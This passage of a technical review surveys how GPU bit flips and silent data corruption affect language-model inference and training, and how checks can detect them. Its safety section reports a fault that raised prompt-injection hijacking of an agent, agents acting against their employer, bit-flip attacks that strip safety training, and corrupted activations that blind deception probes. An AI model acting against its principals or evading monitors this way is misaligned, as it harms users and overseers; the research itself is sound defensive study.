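In their instruction-level study, Chai and colleagues measured this absorption by comparing activations with those of a fault-free run and counting how often a deviation in one component changed the output. About 3 to 6 percent of deviations did so in attention and feed-forward layers, and generally less than 2 percent in normalisation layers. The layer that computes the final scores was the most vulnerable in all six models. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18 percent of deviations in that layer changed the output.

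Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three larger models in FP16: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in an activation to imitate an arithmetic error or in a weight to imitate a memory error.

Huang and colleagues corrupted activations at different depths of Phi while it produced the first token of its answer to school science questions. The undamaged model answered 85.2 percent correctly. Accuracy fell to between 81.3 and 82.2 percent when the error was in one of the first 29 blocks of layers, and to about 80.3 percent when it was in one of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers correct earlier errors. But an early error still reduced accuracy by about three-quarters as much as a late one, so the correction seems modest in this test.

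The most vulnerable layers vary between models and aren't always the final ones. Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B was by far its most vulnerable, with an error rate of almost 30 percent, while GPT-2's vulnerable layers were scattered through the network. In the tests that deleted or swapped layers, changes at both ends of the network did the most harm.

The feed-forward part of a block expands the vector and then shrinks it. In the last block of Phi, errors in the shrinking step lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 76.8 percent, while the expanding step was the most resilient part. Huang and colleagues think expansion dilutes an error and shrinking concentrates it. Position may also matter, because the result of the shrinking step goes straight into the residual connection, whereas an error in the expanding step first passes through an activation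 function and another multiplication.

A correct activation can also amplify an error in a weight. A weight that is wrong by $\Delta w$ changes a sum by $x\,\Delta w$, where $x$ is the activation it multiplies. *Rotated Robustness (2026)* traced some rare, catastrophic failures of the small model OPT-125M to weights that multiply one unusually large activation. Its size was about 6, while its neighbours were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same weight error would change the sum at least 30 times as much there.

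The position of the flipped bit matters more than any of this. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an activation while Phi processed a yes-or-no question, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 62.8 percent. Flips at the other 15 positions gave accuracies between 80.5 and 92.9 percent. These results are very noisy, since 92.9 percent is well above the 84.0 percent measured without a flip.

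A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so the 21-point loss from flipping that bit would contribute about 1.3 points to the average loss. The average loss from random flips in the same setting was also 1.3 points, so this bit could account for all of it.

*ReaLM (2025)* imitates timing errors by flipping only the higher bits of a result, which should give a different average from random flips.

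### Crashes, nonsense and plausible errors

Chai and colleagues counted crashes as well as wrong outputs. Averaged over their six models, 21.7 percent of runs with a single random fault ended in a crash or a changed output. With eight faults per run, the figure was 85.6 percent. If each fault acted independently, the expected figure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 0.86$$

so several faults seem to do about as much harm together as they would separately.

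Most of these failures were crashes. In another test, with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, the researchers found 200 silent errors. Their description is slightly unclear about whether 200 is the total for all six models. If it is, about 1 percent of faults changed the output silently, which would fit their tests of individual bit positions. Crashes would then be nearly 20 times as common as silent errors, mainly because many faults damaged a memory address or another number that controls the program. Studies that corrupt only weights or activations leave out these crashes.

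Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, with over 13 million injected faults. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B, on tasks including multiple-choice questions, mathematics, translation and summarisation. Each fault flipped one or two bits in a calculated result, or two bits in a weight. They didn't test single-bit flips in weights because ECC would correct them.

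Performance fell by 2.28 percent on average and by 13.09 percent in the worst case. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, scores rose considerably when the faults were in calculations. Average performance can understate how many answers changed, because answers that become correct cancel out answers that become wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that text quality could decline significantly even when a model appeared resilient when measured by accuracy.

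For questions with a definite answer, Sun and colleagues count a silent error only if the final answer is wrong, while Chai and colleagues count any change in the tokens. If a fault makes a model reach the right answer in different words, it is a silent error by Chai and colleagues' definition but a masked fault by Sun and colleagues'.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted wrong outputs into four types: nonsense tokens, a switch to another language, coherent text with faulty reasoning, and text that stops too early. They flipped random bits in the models' weights at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$ per bit and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming.

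At the lowest rates, nearly all the wrong outputs were coherent but badly reasoned. As the rate rose in the mathematics test, some outputs changed language or stopped early, and at high rates most were nonsense. In the programming test the change was abrupt, and above $10^{-9}$ every corrupted output was nonsense.

We can learn little about hardware from the results at the lowest rates. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so at a rate of $10^{-12}$ one bit flips every nine runs on average. Most of the faulty reasoning at that rate must have come from the model's ordinary mistakes. At $10^{-9}$, about 110 bits flip and about seven of them are top exponent bits, so it isn't surprising that models collapse at slightly higher rates.

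Errors can have further consequences when a language model acts as an agent, repeatedly using software tools and reading their output. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits of one weight in each of more than 4,300 tests, and compared these with over 2,400 undamaged runs. The table shows the results for AgentDojo, a set of multi-step tasks.

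| Model | Runs that repeated one token endlessly | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call by noticing that nothing had changed or by checking the required format. They never recovered from endless repetition, partly because the test software ended a run when the agent made no progress.

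The normalisation example suggests one possible cause of the repetition. If a damaged weight creates a huge activation at every step, the final scores depend mainly on that activation and very little on the text, so the same token could score highest each time. Rubey and colleagues did not trace the cause. The 61.4 percent for Qwen3.8 is hard to attribute to a single damaged weight when another model has only 2.3 percent. Comparing these figures with the rate of malformed calls in undamaged runs would show how much the faults contributed.

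### Errors while reading and while writing

A language model first processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache, a stage called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Huang and colleagues treated calculating the first token as a separate stage and corrupted one activation in each stage. The table gives the average accuracy of their three models, in percent.

| Task | No error | Error in prefill | Error at first token | Error at a later token |
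|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |

Errors at the first token did the most harm. In the yes-or-no test, that token was the answer, so later errors could hardly matter. In a program or mathematical solution, the first token can influence the rest of the text.

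These figures assume exactly one error in each stage. Accidental faults occur in proportion to the time a stage takes, and the first token of a 500-token answer is only one of 500 steps. The first token is therefore a good target for an attacker who can time a fault, but it accounts for little of the accidental risk in long answers.

A flipped weight did less harm than a flipped activation at the first token of a yes-or-no answer, but more harm in the programming test, where the model kept using the flipped weight. Programming accuracy was 38.2 percent after a weight error in prefill.

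Faults at some later tokens do much more harm than faults at others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions the final answer stayed correct almost every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. They suspect that the tokens at those two positions were important to the calculation, such as numbers, rather than words like "the".

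They also flipped bits directly in the KV cache, which lowered accuracy on the science questions by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. This fits Yamamoto and Matsuura's finding that a changed response is often still correct. However, some layers may be more vulnerable than average. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5 percent with errors in layer 8 of the cache, but 73.3 percent with errors in layer 9.

### Mixture-of-experts models

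A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. An error in an expert's weights has no effect when the router doesn't choose that expert.

The evidence that mixture-of-experts models are more robust than dense ones is mixed. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model, with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series, which used 20 to 30 percent of its experts on their tests. On the science questions, a weight error in prefill lowered the dense model's score by 1.4 points and the mixture-of-experts model's by 0.7. An activation error lowered them by 1.1 and 1.3 points respectively, so the mixture-of-experts model had no clear advantage.

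Sun and colleagues compared a different pair of models and found that the mixture-of-experts model was less robust on multiple-choice questions but more robust when writing text. They suggest that an error can make the router choose the wrong expert, which matters most when the model has only one chance to answer. In a longer text, a damaged expert may not be used again for later tokens. Neither comparison separates the effect of the router from the effects of other differences between the models, such as size and training.

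The mixture-of-experts design has no obvious benefit against activation errors in particular, because a wrong activation arises in a calculation the model is using.

### Long reasoning and short answers

A long answer gives an error more time to spread, but it also gives the model more chances to correct it. Sun and colleagues found that text-generation tasks were more vulnerable than multiple-choice tasks, and that complex reasoning tasks were the most vulnerable. On reasoning tasks, though, models were more reliable when they wrote out intermediate steps, because they could recover from a corrupted token.

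Chai and colleagues found the opposite ranking of tasks. Their models were relatively robust on GSM8K, and some still answered correctly about 60 percent of the time after eight faults. Performance fell most steeply on summaries and ordinary text prediction. But they used only one example from each dataset, and for GSM8K they chose a problem that the model always solved when there were no faults. The scores for summaries and text prediction also depend on the exact words, while a model can solve a mathematics problem in many wordings.

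All these experiments also fix the number of faults per answer, whatever its length. If faults occur at a constant rate on a real GPU, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens will encounter about 100 times as many faults during generation as one that writes 100. If faults are rare, the long answer would still be about 50 times as likely to go wrong even if writing out the steps halved the chance that each fault spoils the answer. The difference would be smaller once faults during prompt reading are included, because reading the prompt takes up a larger share of the total time for a short answer.

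### How often would a user miss the change?

No experiment described here measured what share of realistic GPU faults lead to a fluent but wrong answer. The table lists the closest figures. They come from different models and kinds of fault, so they can't be added together.

| Outcome | Closest measurement | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | About 20% of single instruction faults (Chai and colleagues) | Yes |
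| Endless repetition | 1–11% of agent runs with a damaged weight (Rubey and colleagues) | Yes, unless nobody reads the output |
| Fluent but wrong | About 4% of previously correct answers after one cached value changed (Yamamoto and Matsuura) | Often not |
| Different wording, still correct | About 61% in the same experiment | Almost never |
| No change | About 78% of single instruction faults (Chai and colleagues) | There is nothing to notice |

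A user would probably miss most of the errors in the third row, but judging by the first two rows, many harmful faults are noticeable. Someone who sees a crash or a page of repeated tokens may restart the program without suspecting the GPU.

Agents increase the risk because people may not read every step. Rubey and colleagues describe cases in which a damaged model misread a number, changed a transaction without good reason or reported a problem to the wrong person. Each action had a valid format, so a format check would have accepted it. These cases are examples, and the paper gives no count of how often they happened.

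An operator might also notice higher token use. Across the three agent benchmarks, damaged models produced 38 percent more tokens on average. Runs with endless repetition accounted for 96 percent of the increase, so subtle errors would barely affect token use.

Most of these experiments flipped one or two random bits. More realistic faults could change the proportions considerably. A fault that corrupts half a layer might produce nonsense more often than a single flip, while one that changes only low mantissa bits might have no visible effect.

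### Refusals, safety and internal readings

Accuracy doesn't show whether a fault makes a model less safe. Rubey and colleagues tested safety with two kinds of agent task. In AgentDojo, they measured how often an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Among runs in which the agent still completed its assigned task, random faults changed the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points on all three models.

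One fault had a much larger effect. The researchers chose a fault that had led to a successful attack and tested the same damaged model on all the tasks. The attack's success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent in tasks that imitated the messaging service Slack. The model completed its ordinary tasks as well as before (58 percent, compared with 56). An average over many random faults can therefore hide a rare one that weakens a model's security without making it less useful.

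The other tasks gave agents an opportunity to act harmfully, for example against their employer's interests. The share of runs in which Qwen3.6 did so rose from 33 to 42 percent, but it fell slightly for the other two models. The researchers say that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

These faults were in weights, so they lasted for the whole run. A single wrong activation would normally have a shorter effect, but it could still cause an agent to take a harmful action.

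Attackers can also choose which weights to change. According to *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety? (2026)*, an earlier attack called PrisonBreak used targeted bit flips to defeat a model's safety training while largely preserving its ordinary abilities. This result doesn't show how often an accidental fault would selectively remove refusals, or whether a wrong activation could have the same effect.

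None of the experiments described here measured how often a model refuses harmful requests after random errors in its activations. They also didn't test how such errors affect probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, for example to detect whether the model is being deceptive.

The same fault could affect a probe's score and the model's output differently. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so an error of $\delta$ in activation $i$ changes the score by $p_i\delta$, where $p_i$ is the probe's weight for that activation. Later layers may reduce or cancel this error before it reaches the output. A fault in a layer after the probe could change the output without changing the probe's score for that token.

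A probe would give the normalised vector from the earlier example, (2.0, −0.00004, 0.00002, −0.00002), almost the same score whatever the last three values had been before the fault. That score might look normal but would contain almost no information about what the model was doing.

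## Lasting effects when errors occur during training

A wrong activation during training can change the model's weights, which affects everything the model computes afterwards. In a finished model, the same error leaves the weights correct and usually doesn't affect the next input.

### From one activation to every copy of the weights

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the loss. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss.

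A wrong activation can corrupt the gradients in two ways. It can change the predictions and the loss, and so the values with which the backward pass starts. It also enters some gradients directly. For a layer $C = AB$, with activations $A$, weights $B$ and loss $L$, the gradient of one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_{kj}} = \sum_i A_{ik}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_{ij}}$$

The software usually saves $A$ from the forward pass for this calculation. A wrong $A_{ik}$ can therefore corrupt the gradients of all the weights in row $k$, even if later layers cancelled out the error before it reached the loss. Some software saves memory by recomputing activations in the backward pass, which may remove a one-off error.

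Large training runs commonly keep $N$ identical copies of the model on different GPUs. Each copy processes different examples, and the GPUs average their gradients before every update. An error of $\delta$ in one gradient becomes $\delta/N$ in the average. With a thousand copies, an error of 49,152 still adds about 49 to the average, and infinity or NaN doesn't shrink. Every copy then makes the same wrong update, so comparing the copies' weights would not reveal the fault.

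### How long one bad gradient lingers

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, these optimisers keep a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

The update size is roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. After $k$ more steps, a fraction $\beta^k$ of an error's original contribution remains in the average.

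| Decay $\beta$ | Steps until less than half remains | Steps until less than 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

Altenbernd and colleagues used common values of 0.9 for $m$ and 0.999 for $v$. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1, except for one step in which a fault makes it 1,000. In that step $m$ jumps to about 101 and $\sqrt{v}$ to about 32, so the update is three times its normal size. The updates stay too large for another 11 steps. By then $m$ has mostly recovered but $v$ has not, so the updates become too small. A hundred steps after the fault, they are 3 percent of their normal size.

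Training software normally prevents such extreme cases by clipping. If the combined length of all the gradients exceeds a limit, the software shrinks them all by the same factor. This limits the effect of the bad gradient, but it also shrinks the correct gradients in that step so much that they contribute almost nothing.

Clipping can also go wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues found that if the combined length becomes infinite, the software multiplies every gradient by zero. The optimiser then updates the weights using only gradients from earlier steps, and the work of every GPU in that step is lost. This happens only when the gradients are finite but their squares overflow, because an infinite gradient multiplied by zero gives NaN. When the researchers switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient made the running average $v$ infinite. Training stopped permanently because an infinite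 average never decays.

The table covers only the optimiser's state, $m$ and $v$. A weight that has already changed does not return to its earlier value when $m$ and $v$ recover, unless later gradients push it back.

### Training on faulty production machines

The best evidence from real hardware comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by researchers at Harvard and Amazon. They obtained 15 healthy machines and 15 that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing silent errors. The provider's tests include a small training run whose results must match stored correct values. Some of the faulty machines passed these tests at first and failed only after customers had used them for training. The paper calls the chips "accelerators" and doesn't name them, so they may not be GPUs.

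The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using the same data and a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty machine.

To measure individual errors, the researchers compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block with the correct values, then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. The share of wrong values from attention in the forward pass was below 0.002 percent on 13 machines and almost 3 percent on the worst. The errors came in bursts with long gaps between them. In the worst case on one machine, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 1,000 times their correct size.

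This test probably undercounted the errors, because the constant comparisons kept the chips less busy. One machine rarely made errors during the test but made them at every step when the researchers compared results only once per step.

In the once-per-step test, the researchers compared the gradients from the two machines, which started each step with the same weights. The largest difference was 5.1 percent of the length of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the machines it never reached 2 percent. Even large errors in individual activations therefore had little effect on the gradient as a whole, although a small overall difference can still include a large error for a few weights.

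Finally, the researchers let errors accumulate while training a model the size of Llama 3 8B from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty machine matched the loss on the healthy one, but the weights gradually diverged from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights diverged quickly. On most machines the weights diverged at about the same speed, regardless of how often errors occurred.

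This suggests that an error mainly starts the divergence and that training then amplifies it. Diverging weights alone are therefore poor evidence of damage, because a harmless rounding difference could start the same process. The run was also short, covering about 2.6 billion tokens and ending just after the learning rate peaked.

### What happened to the finished models

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, producing 90 models on faulty machines. Most were about as accurate as the models from the healthy machine. The models from two of the faulty machines gave exactly the same answers as those from the healthy machine on all six tasks.

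But two of the 90 models, both from the same machine, scored zero. Random guessing would have done better, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. On one of the two tasks, the loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving the model no time to recover. Models from two other machines had similar jumps midway through training on that task but ended with normal accuracy.

The machine that ruined two models had not looked especially bad in the earlier tests. The worst machine had produced about 17 million times as many wrong values as that one in the forward pass of attention, yet all the models trained on it were normal. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models and workloads, but it suggests that the timing and location of errors can matter more than their number.

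To judge the smaller differences, the researchers trained another model on the healthy machine with the examples in a different order. They conclude that hardware errors changed no more answers than reordering did. Their results mostly support this conclusion, except on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Reordering changed 14.6 percent of the answers on that set, while training on six faulty machines changed more, from slightly above that figure to 21.5 percent. The researchers tested only one alternative order, so it is unclear whether the excess is more than normal variation between training runs.

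*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also used real faulty hardware. It found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was, and linked NaNs to training larger models.

### Which bits and which stage matter

Researchers cannot control where faulty hardware makes an error, so other researchers insert errors themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues first found that only exponent bits measurably affected the loss of their 60-million-parameter model. Then, on an L40S GPU, they flipped bits separately in each of the model's matrix multiplications, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Every fault changed the weights, but almost all the lasting increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass.

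In the forward pass, the clearest effect was in the multiplication that appears to compute attention scores. Some scores rose as high as $10^{20}$, which can make a token attend to only one other token, but the disturbance was brief. In the backward pass, the overall gradient norm rose from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$.

The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. The researchers trained the same model for 1,000 steps with faults in one of the more sensitive multiplications in the backward pass.

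| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs, the models did not fully recover from faults. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps. The final loss was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than without faults, a level that the fault-free models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each fault therefore set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Repeating any step with a suspicious update brought the loss back to normal and slowed training by about 1 percent. The researchers deliberately placed the faults in bits and multiplications where they would do damage, so an average fault should set training back less.

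### Defects that keep returning

*LLM-PRISM* studied permanent and intermittent defects by replaying the simulated H100 error patterns described earlier. It trained two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, in 7,664 runs on 16 GPUs. One GPU was faulty in each run, and its fault rate ranged from once every 1,000 steps to every step.

The main measure of the results was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Depending on the model and number format, between 57 and 76 percent of the runs finished with a perplexity within 1 percent of the normal value. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

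| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages depend on the fault rates that the researchers chose, so they are not the odds for a real defective GPU. The paper ranks FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, as the most resilient because the runs that did not crash had nearly normal perplexity. But FP8 also crashed most often. An operator worried about undetected damage may prefer that, since a crash at least shows that something is wrong.

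*LLM-PRISM* found that runs with faults in up to 1 percent of steps had normal perplexity, but higher rates led to several kinds of failure. In some runs, NaNs appeared so often that the software skipped most updates and learning stalled. Others had no NaNs, but their loss settled above its normal level. In a third group, the loss was almost normal, but the weights kept drifting away from those of the model trained without faults. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 run still reached a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 percent of runs had perplexities above 192.

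The researchers gave some of the larger models two language tests: filling in missing words from children's books and working out what pronouns refer to. The most worrying result is that models with nearly normal perplexity, including some whose loss had spiked and recovered, scored lower than undamaged ones. Even these models are small, and scores can vary between undamaged runs too, so small drops are weak evidence. It would be worth repeating the tests on a larger model, with many undamaged runs for comparison.

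*LLM-PRISM* also reports that faults do more damage if they start earlier in training. However, the faults continued once they started, so an earlier start also meant more faulty steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of faulty steps.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the largest rise in loss during a run with the rise that remained at the end. They used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, and corrupted one kind of calculation at a time. In 1 percent of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

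In the forward pass, errors in attention values and feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in queries and keys barely disturbed the loss at first but left the largest increases at the end. The attention formula limits the size of these errors, but they can still make the model attend to the wrong tokens, and the weights then adapt to the wrong pattern. This reasonably explains the small initial effect, but explains less clearly why the damage lasts. The SmolLM2 runs ended about 800 steps after the corrupted period began, so "lasting" here means only up to that point.

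An error's location mattered much less in the backward pass. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these makes the gradient much larger.

Xia and colleagues built a three-part protection method on these findings:

- **Queries and keys.** The GPU computes them twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- **Other forward calculations.** The software measures how much each residual connection changes the typical size of the activations, and compares each GPU with the median of the others. It does this in only four layers.
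- **Gradients.** The software multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. This changes which exponent bits are 1, so that a flip more often shrinks a gradient instead of enlarging it.

For example, a gradient of $2^{-20}$ in BF16 has the exponent 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling by $2^{15}$, the exponent is 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. The top bit is still 0, because this scaling changes it to 1 only for gradients of at least $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006.

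If either forward check raises an alarm, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step. Xia and colleagues tested the method by training Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights on six A100s, with a fault in almost every step. The table gives the increase in perplexity, with the Llama result first.

| Numbers corrupted per fault | No protection | Full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 / 5.4 | About 0 / about 0 |
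| 100,000 | Training failed | 0.17 / 0.18 |

The method slowed training by 1.7 percent on Llama and 6.8 percent on Qwen. With 10 corrupted numbers per fault, it missed more than half of the forward errors, but the final models were nearly normal, so the missed errors must have done little harm to the loss. They were often in the attention scores and weights, which the GPU computes after the protected queries and keys.

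Scaling the gradients alone reduced the perplexity increase on Llama from 4.04 to 0.07, while checking only the queries and keys, which the paper emphasises, reduced it to 4.00. Most of the damage from small faults thus seems to have come from the backward pass, as in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues.

The method is also designed for errors that occur only once. A permanently defective circuit could make the same mistake in both calculations of the queries and keys, so the fingerprints would match. Repeating the whole step on the same GPU might not help either.

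### Why the studies disagree about the forward pass

Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, but in *LLM-PRISM*, wrong forward outputs were among the most harmful errors, with crash rates of about 60 percent at high fault rates. The size of the faults probably explains much of this difference. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit in the input of a small part of the GPU, while *LLM-PRISM* replayed patterns that could corrupt a whole patch or row of a matrix.

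The studies also seem to disagree about the backward pass. *LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, and suggests that averaging over the GPUs dilutes them. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so their errors weren't diluted in this way. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a forward error on one GPU also reaches the others only through averaged gradients. It may matter more that a forward error can corrupt the gradients of many layers, whereas an error in a weight's gradient is confined to that weight.

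The effect of model size is unclear. In *LLM-PRISM*, 13.8 percent of FP16 runs with the larger model ended with a changed perplexity, compared with 11.0 percent for the smaller one. In the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, the largest model degraded slightly less than the others, but they ran it only three times and with a different mix of bits. The injection studies here used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

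All the injection studies chose the faulty steps at random, but errors from real defects may not occur at random. Zheng and colleagues found that defective GPUs often fail only on particular training data. Such a GPU might repeatedly corrupt the same kind of example, and those errors would be less likely to cancel out than random ones.

### Does training heal itself?

Training can be expected to recover somewhat from an error, because each new gradient depends on the current weights and so points towards a lower loss from wherever the error has left them. Omidi and colleagues found that training at low voltage made small image classifiers more robust. Google reported one corrupted step in 6,700 for a run on its own chips, which is lower than the fault rates in the injection studies, although a single defective machine can make errors in every step.

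After a rare fault, the training loss often returns to normal, but each fault can set the model back by dozens of steps. Recovery also takes time, and there may not be enough left if the fault occurs near the end of training. The weights generally don't return to what they would have been without the fault, but this is also true after a harmless change in the order of the data.

| Outcome | Real faulty hardware | Inserted errors |
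|---|---|---|
| Loss spike that fades | Yes, in fine-tuning | Yes |
| Slower convergence | Not observed | Yes |
| Obviously ruined model | Yes, 2 of 90 fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Normal loss, different weights | Yes | Yes |
| Normal loss, lower ability | Not established | Yes, in a small model |

An operator would notice a ruined model and might notice a spike in the loss. Slower convergence is harder to recognise without an undamaged run for comparison, and nobody would pay for one at full scale. A model that had a normal loss but had lost some ability could reach users if the operator's tests didn't cover that ability.

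None of these studies tested whether errors during training change a model's behaviour in other ways, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or follows instructions hidden in a document. Planting a backdoor requires faults that repeatedly hit chosen activations, so random errors are unlikely to create one. They could more plausibly weaken safety training, because safety fine-tuning is relatively short and an error near its end would leave little time for correction. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning copies of the same model to refuse harmful requests, some on healthy machines and some on faulty ones, and comparing their answers to such requests. Repeating the runs with the training data in different orders would show how much the answers normally vary.

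## Detecting and containing corrupted activations

ECC doesn't protect calculations, so software has to check the results as the network runs, or repeat some of the work on another machine and compare. The most sensitive checks tend to add the most overhead. Engineers designed most of these checks to catch accidental errors, so an attacker who knows how a check works may be able to avoid it.

### Range limits

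The simplest check is a limit on the size of an activation. An operator can record the largest values that each layer produces on healthy hardware and treat anything well above them as an error. The software then repeats the calculation or replaces the value, for example with zero. A limit catches the huge values that flipped exponent bits often produce, but misses any error that stays in range, including a value that wrongly becomes zero. If the limit is too tight, it also cuts off the very large activations that some language models normally produce.

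Software can also calculate a limit from the numbers that enter a multiplication. Suppose that a layer multiplies activations $A$ by weights $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an entry of $AB$ can't exceed the length of its row in $A$ times the length of its column in $B$. The second row of $A$ has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the second column of $B$ has length $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$, so the bottom-right entry can be at most 50. A check against this bound catches a fault that changes the entry from 50 to 58, but misses one that changes it to 42.

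The limit equals the correct answer here only because (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit is typically about 64 times the size of their dot product, so an output could become dozens of times too large without exceeding the limit.

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) tested an even looser version of the check, which uses one limit for the whole matrix, based on its longest row and column. In the example that limit is also 50, so the 22 could double to 44 undetected. The advantage is speed, as the check slowed language models by less than 5 percent, and hardly at all for those with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

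### Statistical monitors

A statistical monitor compares the distribution of a layer's activations with their usual distribution. In the earlier example of eight activations, a control fault set half of them to zero and lowered their average from 0.875 to 0.44. Every wrong value was in range, but a monitor could detect the lower average. The flipped mantissa bit in the same example lowered the average only to 0.84. In a layer of thousands of activations, the effect of one such flip would be indistinguishable from normal variation between inputs.

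Dr. DNA, a detector from 2024, uses error signatures in the distribution of neuron activations to detect silent errors with high precision, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. In the strict sense, high precision means that few alarms are false. It doesn't measure how many errors the detector misses. An unusual input can also shift the distribution, so an operator would probably have to recalibrate such a monitor whenever the model or its users' requests changed.

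### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum can catch much smaller errors because it tests an equation instead of a limit. The column sums of $A$ in the example are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. Multiplying them by $B$ predicts the column sums of the result:

$$(4,\;6)\,B=(62,\;72)$$

The columns of $AB$ do add up to 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80, which doesn't match. A change to 42 would also break the match.

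The same method works for rows. The row sums of $B$ are 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by them gives the expected row sums of the product, 41 and 93. After the fault, the second row adds up to 101. Together, the two checks show that the value in the second row and second column is 8 too large, so the software can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

A checksum can't catch an activation that was already wrong when the check began. Suppose the 4 in $A$ had earlier become 5. The column sums of $A$ would then be 4 and 7, so the expected column sums of the product would be 69 and 80, and the columns of the wrong product would add up to those numbers. Checksums also don't cover the steps between multiplications, such as normalisation. They can catch a bit flip in a stored weight, but only if the software added up the weights while they were still correct.

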